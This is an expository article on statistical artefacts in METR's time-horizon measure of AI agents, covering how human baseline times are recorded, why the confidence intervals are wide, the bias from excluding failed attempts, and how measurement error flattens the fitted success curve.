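# Statistical artefacts in how AI agents' success falls with task length

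## How AI success is measured against task length

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task on its own, using tools such as a command line and a code interpreter. Agents do well on software tasks that take a person seconds or minutes, and fail more often on tasks that take a person hours. In March 2025, METR, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, introduced a measure based on this decline, called the "time horizon". It is the task length, measured by how long a person takes, at which an agent's estimated chance of success equals a chosen level, usually 50%. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The time horizon does not measure how long the agent itself works, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

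Time horizons are now used well beyond METR. The best-known chart in the field plots the horizons of successive agents against their release dates, and people who want AI development to slow down have relied on it heavily. But Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that a horizon is a statistical estimate rather than a direct measurement of something physical. It depends on how long people took to do the tasks, which tasks METR chose, and the curve METR fitted to the results.

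### From timed attempts to a curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) measures a task's length by how long skilled people take to complete it. Most of these people are contractors in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and they generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. Each timed attempt is called a baseline, and the person who makes it is a baseliner. METR discards failed baselines and takes the geometric mean of the successful ones, which means averaging the logarithms of the times and converting back. It uses this instead of the ordinary mean because times for the same task are spread roughly symmetrically on a log scale, so taking twice as long as the typical person is about as common as taking half as long. The result is the task's human time.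 If a task has no usable baseline, METR uses an estimate by a researcher or an expert. Both methods only approximate the true human time, which is the typical time that many qualified people would take.

Each agent then attempts the same tasks several times, because it can pass on one run and fail on the next. Kwa and colleagues ran each agent about eight times per task, and METR now launches six runs. A program scores every run, and METR converts the score to success or failure. On tasks with a continuous score, a run counts as a success if it reaches a threshold based on human performance.

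The last step is a logistic regression, fitted separately for each agent:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $p$ is the agent's probability of success on a task and $t$ is the task's human time. The fit finds the two remaining numbers, $h$ and $\beta$. When $t$ equals $h$ the bracket is zero and $\sigma(0)$ is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The other number, $\beta$, is the slope: how fast the success curve falls per unit of log human time. Its meaning is easier to see in terms of odds, the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. With natural logarithms, the formula rearranges to

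$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{\beta}$$

Each doubling of human time multiplies the odds of success by $2^{-\beta}$. The success rate falls almost abruptly around $h$ when $\beta$ is large, and gradually over a wide range of task lengths when it is small.

The 80% horizon follows directly. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4, so $(h/t)^{\beta} = 4$, and solving for $t$ gives

$$t_{80} = h\left(\frac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

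METR's report on OpenAI's GPT-5 gave a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is 25/137, or about 0.18, which implies a slope of $\beta = \ln 4 / \ln(137/25) \approx 0.81$. Every doubling of human time then cuts GPT-5's odds of success to about 57% of what they were, and the curve predicts success on roughly a quarter of eight-hour tasks. If the true slope were 1 and the 50% horizon were the same, the 80% horizon would be 34 minutes. An error that only flattens the curve can thus make an agent look less reliable than it is without changing the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between about 0.8 and 1.

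The method borrows from item response theory, the branch of statistics behind many standardised tests. Item response theory normally estimates a question's difficulty from which test-takers get it right. METR instead fixes the difficulty in advance as the logarithm of human time and estimates only the agent's ability. This lets METR state ability in minutes and hours, and fit each agent separately. It also means that the regression treats the human times as exact. If METR has recorded a one-hour task as a three-hour task, that task is in the wrong place on the horizontal axis for every agent, and the agents' results cannot correct the error.

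An agent with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length can always solve some of them, never solve others, and solve the rest only on some runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts current results, reports that GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always fails on another third, and has results that vary from run to run on the rest. So much of the uncertainty in $p$ comes from differences between tasks of similar length, and comparatively little from chance variation between runs of the same task.

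Nguyen and Fithian define the success curve as an agent's average success on tasks that take humans a given time, where the tasks are drawn from some distribution. The horizon is the human time at which that average crosses a chosen level, such as 50%, so a different distribution of tasks gives a different horizon for the same agent. Their definition also assumes that the curve falls strictly as human time grows, since otherwise it might cross the chosen level more than once or never.

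### The tasks

The 2025 paper used 170 tasks from three suites. In January 2026, METR (2026) added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53 others, producing a set of 228 called Time Horizon 1.1.

| Suite | Tasks in 2025 | Tasks in version 1.1 | Human time (2025 paper) | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) | 66 | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Single steps, such as picking the shell script out of four file names |
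| HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) | 97 | 157 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 5 | 8 hours | Open-ended machine learning research engineering |

In a nine-minute HCAST task, the agent has to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. In a 56-minute task, it has to infer from examples how to transform data and write a script to do so. In an eight-hour task, it has to make a financial backtesting tool run thirty times faster by writing custom GPU code.

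The three suites were developed separately, and this affects the data. METR wrote the SWAA tasks to measure early models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, which solved none of the longer tasks. METR employees did the SWAA baselines in a purpose-built web application, because the usual set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds of overhead, too much for a task that takes two seconds. Outside contractors did the HCAST baselines. For RE-Bench, people worked for a fixed eight hours and tried to score as high as they could. METR therefore assigns every RE-Bench task a human time of eight hours, and counts an agent as successful if it matches the average score of people who spent seven to nine hours. Few tasks fall between the longest SWAA tasks and the bulk of HCAST, which starts at about four minutes of human time.

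Many tasks are also closely related. One family consists of building crossword puzzles of different sizes, and an agent that can fill a three-by-three grid has a good chance of filling the next size up. The 228 tasks fall into 79 families of 1 to 20 tasks each. If every task counted equally, a few large families would dominate the fit, so METR gives each task a weight of $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the size of its family. A family of 16 tasks therefore has four times the total weight of a single-task family, instead of 16 times. METR chooses the $h$ and $\beta$ that make the observed successes and failures most probable under these weights. Until March 2026, METR's code also mistakenly penalized steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow. METR found that removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent agents by up to 20%.

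### Why the intervals are so wide

METR estimates the uncertainty of a horizon with a hierarchical bootstrap, which imitates collecting new data by drawing repeatedly from the existing data. Each repetition draws 79 families at random, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It draws tasks within each family in the same way, then runs within each task, and fits the curve again to get a new horizon. Kwa and colleagues repeated this 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval. Drawing whole families first accounts for the way related tasks tend to succeed or fail together. A bootstrap over single tasks would treat twenty crossword-like puzzles as twenty independent pieces of evidence, which would make the interval too narrow.

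Even so, the intervals are very wide. On the original 170 tasks METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes, or 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 110 to 1,268 minutes. That is anywhere from under two hours to over 21. On the 228 tasks of version 1.1 the same agent came out at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. (Both figures predate the correction of March 2026.)

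Little of this width comes from luck in individual runs. When METR moved to new evaluation software, it reran Claude Opus 4.5 on the old tasks and got 270 minutes instead of 289, a change of 7%, while the interval for the same agent on the same tasks spans a factor of more than ten. Results for other agents changed more, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 going from 122 minutes to 164, but these changes are still small compared with the intervals. The intervals are wide mostly because the number of tasks is limited and tasks that take humans the same time differ greatly in how hard agents find them, so the result depends heavily on which tasks are in the sample.

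For strong agents, the estimate is most uncertain on the upper side. The point where a curve crosses 50% depends on tasks around and above that length, and the original suite had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more. Some bootstrap samples leave out several of the long tasks that the agent fails. These samples contain little evidence of where success drops to 50%, so the fitted crossing can land at a much longer task length. Many short and medium tasks constrain the curve on the lower side. This is why the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 extended to 4.4 times the estimate above but only a factor of 2.6 below. Version 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the upper bound fell to 2.3 times the estimate.

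Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after its predecessor. Its 50% horizon was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, advised against taking these figures literally.

Because the errors have a common source, they are also correlated across agents. A suite that happens to contain easy long tasks raises every agent's horizon, so Kwa and colleagues trusted the growth of horizons over time more than the horizon of any one agent.

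The bootstrap also leaves out noise in the human times, which METR lists as an important source of uncertainty that its model does not include. It resamples families, tasks and runs, but each task keeps its recorded human time, and every resample uses a logistic curve. The interval is therefore a fair guide to what another draw of similar tasks would give if they were timed in the same way and run through the same formula, but it does not account for errors that all those draws would share.

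### The published decline, and where the suite runs out

Kwa and colleagues averaged the success rate on each task over all the agents and regressed that average on the logarithm of the time humans take to do the task. Average success falls as human time increases, and log human time accounts for 83% of the variation in average success ($R^2$ = 0.83).

That is a strong relation for this kind of data, but it doesn't support every use people make of the curve. The average covers agents from GPT-2, with a horizon of two seconds, to OpenAI's o3, with a horizon of 110 minutes. Each agent's success falls over a different range of human time, so averaging the curves produces a long, nearly straight slope that need not resemble any single agent's curve. The $R^2$ is therefore weak evidence about $\beta$. Part of the relation also comes from differences between the three task suites, which differ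 in kind as well as in length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on every SWAA task, on 58% of HCAST and on 4% of RE-Bench, and the fits for individual agents show a jump between the SWAA and HCAST tasks.

By 2026 the best agents were close to the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) noted that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results page, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives that agent's horizon as "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks have a human time of 16 hours or more. The human times for the longer tasks are also mostly estimates, since METR had timed people on just five of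 the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the other 26.

METR has since extended the suite. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November 2026, reports new measurements. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the additions include tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the original suite. Longer tasks extend the range the suite can measure, but timing people on them is also the most expensive, so measurements of more capable agents still have the problem of relying on estimated human times.

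### What an artefact would be

A statistical artefact here is a feature of the fitted curve that comes from how researchers recorded human times, selected tasks or chose the curve's formula. It would change or disappear with exact human times, different tasks or a more flexible curve.

Checking the curve for artefacts means asking three questions, which can have different answers: whether agents do succeed less often as true human time grows, whether the slope is right, and whether the horizons that METR reads off the curve are right. If METR had recorded every human time at exactly twice its true value, the decline and its slope would not change, because doubling every $t$ only shifts the curve sideways on a log scale. Every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time of horizons would not change, because a constant factor cancels out. *Robustness check of METR’s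 time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, similarly found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

There are several candidates for artefacts of this kind:

- Random error in the human times scatters tasks along the horizontal axis, which tends to flatten the fitted curve, an effect known as attenuation.
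- Regression to the mean affects the top of the scale, since the tasks with the longest recorded times are partly those whose times came out too high by chance, and this can inflate the horizons of the strongest agents.
- Systematic error, for instance from counting only the baselines that succeeded, can shift or stretch the time axis.
- The choice of tasks can create or bend a decline if the long tasks in the suite are hard for agents for reasons other than their length.
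- Human time may follow difficulty for AI unevenly, and Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely rises at all between about 2 and 30 minutes.
- The logistic formula imposes its own shape, so that a few failures on very easy tasks can tilt the whole curve and move the horizon at the other end.

METR considers the task distribution the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. It is the only source discussed here that the published intervals are meant to cover.

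Even a decline with none of these faults would not show why agents fail more on longer tasks. One explanation is that longer tasks offer more opportunities to go wrong. If an agent that has not yet failed always fails at the same rate (a constant hazard), its chance of success falls exponentially with task length, whereas METR fits a logistic curve.

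## How accurate the human times are

Some errors in METR's human times are random, making some estimates too long and others too short. On a log scale, these errors average out to roughly zero. Other errors bias the times for many tasks in the same direction, and more baselines of the same kind would not remove them.

### How METR arrives at a human time

METR records baseliners' screens and audio during HCAST tasks so that reviewers can catch cheating. Kwa and colleagues paid baseliners a bonus for completing a task and another for completing it faster than other baseliners. They discarded failed attempts and those with other problems, such as the use of forbidden AI tools. They collected three or four baselines for each of the much shorter SWAA tasks.

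The 2025 paper used about 800 baselines, which took 2,529 hours. Only 558 of them were on HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, and 286 of those succeeded, which is between three and four per baselined task. They are also unevenly spread. A METR researcher, commenting on the blog post *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, wrote that tasks often have zero to two baselines.

In the 2025 suite, 21 tasks had no usable baseline. All of them were in HCAST, where they made up more than a fifth of the tasks. METR estimates the human time for a task if nobody attempted it or nobody succeeded at it. The estimates draw on the times of similar tasks that have successful baselines, and on quality-assurance runs, in which someone checks that a task works but doesn't follow the strict baseline rules. METR can revise the estimates, and for version 1.1 it changed the human times of 26 tasks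 that it kept from the original suite.

Estimates matter most for long tasks. METR counted six of the 14 tasks of eight hours or more as baselined in the original suite, but only five of 31 in version 1.1. Those five may be the RE-Bench tasks, since version 1.1 contains exactly five of them, and METR assigned each a time of eight hours. If so, no task of eight hours or more in version 1.1 has a human time that comes from people completing it. In another comment on the same post, a statistician who works with METR expressed surprise that critics did not discuss the estimated tasks more.

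### The size of the random error

METR measured the random error in March 2026. It assumed that each baseline equals the task's true human time multiplied by a random factor, or in logarithms

$$\log b_{ij} = \log t_j + \varepsilon_{ij}, \qquad \varepsilon_{ij} \sim N(0, \sigma^2)$$

where $b_{ij}$ is the time of baseliner $i$ on task $j$, $t_j$ is the true human time, and $\sigma$ is the same for every task. Nobody knows $t_j$, so METR used the geometric mean of the task's baselines in its place. On tasks with several successful baselines, the disagreement between baseliners then gives $\sigma$.

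The standard deviation of baseline times for a task was 0.78 in natural logarithms. In a normal distribution, 80% of values lie within 1.28 standard deviations of the mean. Since 1.28 × 0.78 is almost exactly 1, 80% of baselines lie within a factor of $e^1 \approx 2.7$ of the true human time, which METR rounds to 3. If a task typically takes an hour, one baseline in five will be under 22 minutes or over 2 hours 43 minutes.

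For the estimates, METR looked at tasks where a researcher had written down an estimate and baseliners had later completed the task. It took the measured times as the source of truth and found a log standard deviation of 1.05, which puts 80% of estimates within a factor of about 4. Averaging helps with baselines, because the standard deviation of a mean of $n$ baselines is $0.78/\sqrt{n}$:

| Source of the human time | Log standard deviation | 80% of values within a factor of |
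|---|---|---|
| One baseline | 0.78 | 2.7 |
| Two baselines | 0.55 | 2.0 |
| Three baselines | 0.45 | 1.8 |
| Four baselines | 0.39 | 1.6 |
| Estimate | 1.05 | 3.8 |

An estimate of a task's human time has slightly less than twice the variance of a baseline, which is the measured time of one person doing the task. Timing just one person on a long task that has only an estimate would therefore make its human time considerably more accurate, provided that person finished.

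The figure of 1.05 could be too high or too low. It may be too high because the measured times that METR compared the estimates with are noisy too, which could account for some of the disagreement. If METR treated those times as exact and the typical task had two baselines, the estimates' own error would be $\sqrt{1.05^2 - 0.55^2} \approx 0.89$, or a factor of 3.1 instead of 3.8. The figure may be too low because METR can only check an estimate against a task that somebody completed. The tasks that depend on estimates include some that people tried but nobody completed, and researchers probably estimate those less accurately. The statistician who commented on the blog post recalled hearing that, for some tasks with both kinds of time, only 60% of estimates fell within a factor of three of the baselines, which would mean a standard deviation of about 1.3. This recollection is second-hand and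 the number of tasks is unstated, but it gives some reason to doubt that 1.05 is too high.

The figure for baselines looks more reliable. METR found that the log-normal assumption fitted reasonably well, with no clear sign that the spread varied across tasks. In ErnestScribbler's test of systematic error, horizons moved by a factor of 2.3, which corresponds to a log standard deviation of about 0.83 if the typical difference between people means one standard deviation. This checks METR's calculation more than its data. The true spread is probably somewhat larger, because METR measured the spread only between people who succeeded, which leaves out the slowest people, who gave up or ran out of time.

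An error of a factor of three is small compared with the range of human times in the whole suite, which spans a factor of about 10,000, but large compared with the success curve of a single agent. In the 2025 paper, 80% horizons were only four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so one unlucky baseline can move a task most of the way from one horizon to the other. When ErnestScribbler included the uncertainty in human times, the confidence intervals around horizons became 14% wider. This modest increase is separate from the bias that noise introduces into the curve.

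Because people's times vary, the choice of average also matters. When times follow a log-normal distribution, a few very slow attempts pull the arithmetic mean above the median by a factor of $e^{\sigma^2/2}$, or 1.36 for $\sigma = 0.78$. With only $n$ baselines, the expected gap between the arithmetic and geometric means is nearer $e^{\sigma^2(1-1/n)/2}$, which is 1.22 for three baselines and 1.26 for four. This agrees with METR, which said in January 2026 that using the arithmetic mean would raise its averages by about 25%. The better average depends on its use. Kwa and colleagues found that the geometric mean predicts agents' success better, but someone estimating the total time for a hundred such tasks would want the arithmetic mean, since the slow attempts add more time than the fast ones save.

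None of these calculations can detect an error that all the baseliners on a task share. If confusing instructions add an hour to everyone's time, the times will agree with one another but all be too long.

### Leaving out the failures

Baseliners succeeded on 95% of their attempts at SWAA tasks but on only about half of their attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. Kwa and colleagues report that the success rate on longer tasks was often below 50%, so the recorded human time for a long task is often the average of only the minority of attempts that succeeded. People who would have needed the longest are the most likely to run out of time or patience, so the average is too short.

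Suppose five qualified people would need 2, 4, 6, 10 and 16 hours to finish a task. The geometric mean of these times is 6.0 hours. If everyone stops after eight hours, only three people finish. METR then takes the geometric mean of 2, 4 and 6, so the recorded human time is 3.6 hours, about 40% too short. Entering the two failures as eight-hour times would give 5.0 hours, which is still too short because eight hours is only a lower bound on the time those two people need.

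Statisticians call such an observation censored because it gives only a lower bound on the value. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, combines censored observations with complete ones. In the example, it gives a median of six hours, because the third-fastest of the five people took six hours and the two who did not finish would have taken longer.

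This works only if people stop for reasons unrelated to how much longer they would need. Suppose the ten-hour person expects difficulty and quits after one hour. The standard method, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, removes that person from the count at that point and treats the remaining four as representative. Two of the four finish within four hours and a third at six, so the estimated median drops to between four and six hours. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that METR's payment scheme gave contractors an incentive to guess quickly or give up early, and move on to a task where they expected to earn more.

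The bias also grows with the length of the task. Let $\mu$ be the log of the true human time and $\sigma$ the spread between people, and suppose that everyone stops at a limit $L$. The average log time of those who finish is then

$$\mu - \sigma\,\frac{\phi(a)}{\Phi(a)}, \qquad a = \frac{\log L - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\phi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi(a)$ is the share of a normal distribution below $a$, which is also the share of people who finish. With METR's $\sigma$ of 0.78 and a limit of eight hours, the formula gives:

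| True human time | Share who finish | Recorded human time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 96% | 1.9 hours |
| 4 hours | 81% | 3.1 hours |
| 8 hours | 50% | 4.3 hours |
| 16 hours | 19% | 5.2 hours |

In the table, the time for a two-hour task is nearly right, while a 16-hour task looks barely longer than an eight-hour one. The table illustrates the mechanism and is not an estimate of METR's actual error, because real baseliners quit at many different times and most of the longest tasks have estimated times. The problem still affects those estimates to some extent, since researchers based them partly on successful times for similar tasks.

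METR left out failed attempts partly because some baseliners lacked the expertise for the task. It is right to exclude these people, who might never have finished, because METR is trying to measure how long qualified people typically take. Others seemed to give up because they were bored or interrupted, and the case for excluding them is weaker. Someone who loses interest after three hours needed more than three hours to finish, even though their quitting isn't evidence about whether an agent could do the task. Kwa and colleagues add that measuring how success grows with time on every task would take far more baselines than they could collect.

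Kwa and colleagues at METR expected the human times of their longer tasks to be underestimates, and METR wrote in January 2026 that survival analysis would lengthen its measured times. ErnestScribbler estimated that taking failed attempts into account raises horizons by 28% to 47%. That estimate would be too low if people quit early because they expected a long struggle, and too high if people failed because they lacked the right expertise.

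### The baseliners' own time horizon

The failed attempts also make it possible to measure people the same way as agents. Kwa and colleagues fitted the baseliners' success rate against human time and found a 50% horizon of about 1.5 hours. They had expected about eight hours, because they paid baseliners for up to eight hours per task, and a person given eight hours should finish about half of the tasks that typically take that long. Taken literally, the result would mean that o3, with a horizon of 110 minutes, had already overtaken skilled professionals in spring 2025.

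METR thinks the 1.5-hour figure is artificially low because people had an incentive to quit. Its reviewers saw people give up on tasks that seemed within their abilities.

Part of the gap would exist even if nobody quit, because discarding slow attempts moves hard tasks to shorter recorded times, where their low success rates reduce the measured human horizon. In the table above, half of the people finish a task whose true human time is eight hours, but its recorded time is 4.3 hours. A curve fitted to such data would put the human horizon at about 4.3 hours, although everyone worked for the full eight. Early quitting and missing expertise would then have to explain the remaining drop from 4.3 hours to 1.5.

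The essay *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that agents should be compared with what people achieved on tasks of the same length. It considers a fixed 50% success rate an arbitrary standard for long tasks, since nobody has shown that people would meet it. The baseliners' success falls slowly as tasks get longer, and their fitted curve gives them 22% at 16 hours. Together with their 50% horizon of 1.5 hours, this implies a slope of about 0.53, compared with 0.8 to 1 for the agents in the 2025 paper. An agent can therefore beat the baseliners on shorter tasks and lose to them on longer ones. The essay proposes using the task length at which the two curves cross as the agent's horizon. For GPT-5 this is about 4.5 hours, twice its 50% horizon. The essay finds that this measure has doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for METR's.

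METR's data are poorly suited to comparing AI and human success rates across task lengths, though the comparison is a reasonable one to want. Where the two curves cross depends on how often people succeed at the longest tasks, which they were most tempted to quit and for which METR has the fewest successes. The essay tests this by supposing that better-motivated people would succeed at 16-hour tasks 50% or 80% of the time instead of 22%. AI is then projected to overtake people at every task length about four months later or seven and a half months later, respectively. As the essay acknowledges, the new measure also doesn't correct the recorded times, which are too short, because it uses the same ones. For now, the human curve is better evidence of how contractors behaved under one payment scheme than of what people can do.

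### Whose time, and time spent on what

How long a task truly takes a human also depends on who counts as qualified. Kwa and colleagues tested this by giving issues from one of METR's code repositories to both its maintainers and outside contractors. Four issues have times from both groups. Three took a maintainer five minutes each, and took contractors 69, 81 and 93 minutes. The fourth took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113, and the contractor's solution still needed changes before the maintainers would accept it. Contractors were 5 to 18 times slower. Much of the difference arose because they didn't know the project and had to find out what tools it used and how its parts fitted together.

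The agents' results agreed better with the contractors' times. One of the five-minute jobs was to write simple comments across ten Python files, and the agents failed it in all of about 30 runs. The job took a contractor an hour and a half, which makes those failures much less surprising than they would be for a five-minute task. This is weak evidence because it covers only four issues and three agents, but it supports METR's advice to think of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer.

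On that reading, the contractors' times are wrong only when someone uses a horizon to predict how much of an experienced employee's work an agent could take over. METR says on its results page that its human times probably overestimate how long an expert would take, because baseliners have much less context than professionals doing similar work in their own jobs. Discarding failures biases the times in the opposite direction, but there is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel. Lack of context slows contractors most on work that depends on knowing a particular project, and most METR tasks are deliberately self-contained. Discarding failures has its largest effect on long tasks, whether or not they are self-contained.

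The human times also depend on the skill of the people timed. METR's baseliners are probably better than the average software engineer, which shortens the recorded times, though the best engineers at AI companies would be faster still. Skill may also vary from task to task. METR tries to match people to tasks they have the background for, and only the strongest tend to succeed on hard tasks, so the human time for a hard task may come from more capable people than the time for an easy one. ErnestScribbler identifies this bias, which the available data could not test, and has asked METR for the data needed to test it.

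RE-Bench tasks are assigned a human time of eight hours, and the threshold for success is the average score people reached in that time. If scores are spread evenly around that average, about half of people reach it within eight hours, so the assigned time is fair for the typical person. But the baseliners had access to AI tools, which may have raised their scores. If so, an unaided person would need more than eight hours to reach the threshold, and the assigned time is too short.

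For short tasks, much of the recorded time may have little to do with difficulty. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 baselines and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. The times for the SWAA tasks, METR's shortest, include hardly any of this because the timer starts after the general instructions and stops when the person answers. The two sets of times are therefore not quite comparable.

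If everyone needs five minutes to read a task and submit an answer, a task with five minutes of work has a recorded time of 10 minutes, and one with two hours of work has a recorded time of 125 minutes. The second task involves 24 times as much work, but its recorded time is only 12.5 times as long. This may be one reason why Nguyen and Fithian found that human time predicts difficulty for AI so poorly on tasks of about 2 to 30 minutes.

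Including reading time raises the measured human times for short tasks, and discarding failed attempts lowers them for long tasks. Both effects compress the range of human times, so an agent's success appears to fall faster with task length than it really does. Random error in the times tends to make it appear to fall more slowly.

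## What random error in human times does to the success curve

Random error flattens the success curve because it mixes tasks of different true lengths at the same recorded length. For example, an agent with a slope of 1 might succeed on 80% of tasks that really take an hour, which is odds of 4. If half the tasks recorded as one hour really take four hours and the other half take 15 minutes, its odds are 1 on the longer tasks and 16 on the shorter ones. Its success rates are then 50% and 94%, which average 72%. The longer tasks lower the average more than the shorter ones raise it, because a success rate of 80% can fall further than it can rise.

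On tasks that the agent usually fails, the same mixing raises the average success rate. An agent that succeeds on 20% of tasks of some length would succeed on 28% of a batch mixed in this way. Where the agent's success rate is 50%, the gains and losses cancel. The curve fitted to recorded times is therefore too low for short tasks and too high for long ones, so it falls too gently.

The psychologist Charles Spearman described this effect for correlations in 1904 and gave a formula to undo it. Udny Yule's textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* has a short proof that errors of observation make an observed correlation smaller than the true one. The theory for success-or-failure outcomes came much later, largely from medicine. Stefanski and Carroll (1985), in *Covariate Measurement Error in Logistic Regression*, took up the problem after investigators on the Framingham Heart Study,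 a long-running study of heart disease, asked how much noisy blood pressure readings distorted their results. In one group of men aged 45 to 54, about a quarter of the variation in readings came from differences between readings of the same man. Such noise generally flattens the risk curve in the same way, making the estimated risk too low for people at high risk and too high for people at low risk.

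### Classical and Berkson error

Random error affects the curve differently depending on whether the recorded times scatter around the true times or the true times scatter around the recorded ones.

In classical error, the recorded log time equals the true log time plus noise that is independent of the true time. This happens when an imprecise instrument gives a slightly different reading on each attempt. The noise makes the recorded times more spread out than the true ones.

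In Berkson error, the true log time equals the recorded one plus noise that is independent of the recorded time, so the true times are more spread out than the recorded ones. The statistician Joseph Berkson described it in 1950 in *Are There Two Regressions?*. As *Methods to account for uncertainties in exposure assessment* explains, it typically arises when researchers give every member of a group the same value and the members' true values vary around it. The standard textbook on both kinds of error is *Measurement Error in Nonlinear Models* (Carroll, Ruppert and colleagues, second edition, 2006).

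In course notes based on the first edition, Carroll and Ruppert (2002) suggest asking whether researchers can measure the thing directly and repeat the measurement, in which case the error is classical, or whether they assign a nominal value, in which case it is Berkson. An average of several baselines is a clear case of classical error. The eight hours that METR assigns to every RE-Bench task look more like Berkson error, because the time that a typical person would need to reach the success threshold presumably varies from task to task around that figure. (If eight hours is too short on average, that is a systematic error on top.)

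Researchers' estimates are harder to classify. *Measurement error in time-series analysis* describes a mixture of classical and Berkson error in a study of radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses. The researchers had noisy measurements for some people, which had classical error, and gave everyone else the average for their area, which, if accurate, had Berkson error. METR similarly estimates a task's human time from the times of similar tasks. If an estimator makes the best possible guess from everything known about the task, the true times scatter around the guesses, which is Berkson error. But estimators also make mistakes unrelated to how long the task takes, such as overlooking a difficulty or starting from a similar task whose own time came out too long. These mistakes spread the estimates out more than the true times, which is classical error. Carroll and Ruppert note that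 real errors can have both components, and METR's estimates very likely do.

METR found that estimates differ from baselines with a log standard deviation of 1.05. This figure cannot separate Berkson error from classical error, because the gap between a recorded time and a true time is the same size whichever one scatters around the other. The tasks behind the figure could separate them, because each has both an estimate and a measured time. One could regress the log of the measured time on the log of the estimate. With pure Berkson error the slope would be 1, so tasks with estimates twice as long would take twice as long on average. With classical error the slope would be below 1, because the longest estimates are partly overestimates. Random noise in the baselines would not bias the slope, since they are the outcome rather than the predictor.

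### Deriving the flattened curve

METR fits a logistic curve, but averaging a logistic curve over normally distributed errors gives no simple formula. *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* states that the bias in a logistic regression cannot be quantified exactly. A probit curve, which gets its S-shape from the normal distribution, looks almost the same and can be averaged exactly. With the slope rescaled, the result is a close approximation for logistic curves.

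Write $X$ for the log of a task's true human time, and suppose that across tasks $X$ is normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $\tau^2$. METR records $W = X + \varepsilon$, where the error $\varepsilon$ is normal with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, and is independent of $X$. An agent succeeds with probability

$$P(\text{success} \mid X) = \Phi\big(b(m - X)\big)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$, $b$ is the slope, and $m$ is the log of the agent's true 50% horizon. The reliability ratio is the share of the variance in recorded log times that is variance in true log times:

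$$\lambda = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}$$

It equals 1 if there is no error and approaches 0 as the error grows. For the Framingham men it was about 0.75.

The derivation starts with the distribution of true log times among tasks with the same recorded log time $W$, which is normal with mean $\mu + \lambda(W - \mu)$ and variance $\lambda\sigma^2$. This mean lies between $W$ and $\mu$, the average log time of all tasks, and is closer to $\mu$ when the error is large.

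Next, we average the agent's success over those true times. $\Phi(b(m-X))$ is the probability that a standard normal variable $Z$ is less than $b(m - X)$, or in other words that $Z + bX$ is less than $bm$. Given $W$, the sum $Z + bX$ is itself normal. Its mean is $b[\mu + \lambda(W-\mu)]$ and its variance is $1 + b^2\lambda\sigma^2$, so

$$P(\text{success} \mid W) = \Phi\left(\frac{b\,[\,m - \mu - \lambda(W - \mu)\,]}{\sqrt{1 + b^2\lambda\sigma^2}}\right)$$

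This is another probit curve, so nothing in its shape reveals that the times are noisy. Its slope is

$$b_{\text{obs}} = \frac{b\lambda}{\sqrt{1 + b^2\lambda\sigma^2}}$$

and it crosses 50% where the square bracket is zero, which puts the observed log horizon at

$$m_{\text{obs}} = \mu + \frac{m - \mu}{\lambda}$$

The slope shrinks for two reasons. The factor $\lambda$ appears because a difference between two recorded times overstates the difference between the true times. The square root appears because tasks with the same recorded time still differ in true length, and averaging an S-shaped curve over different lengths flattens it. In a straight-line regression, only the factor $\lambda$ would shrink the slope.

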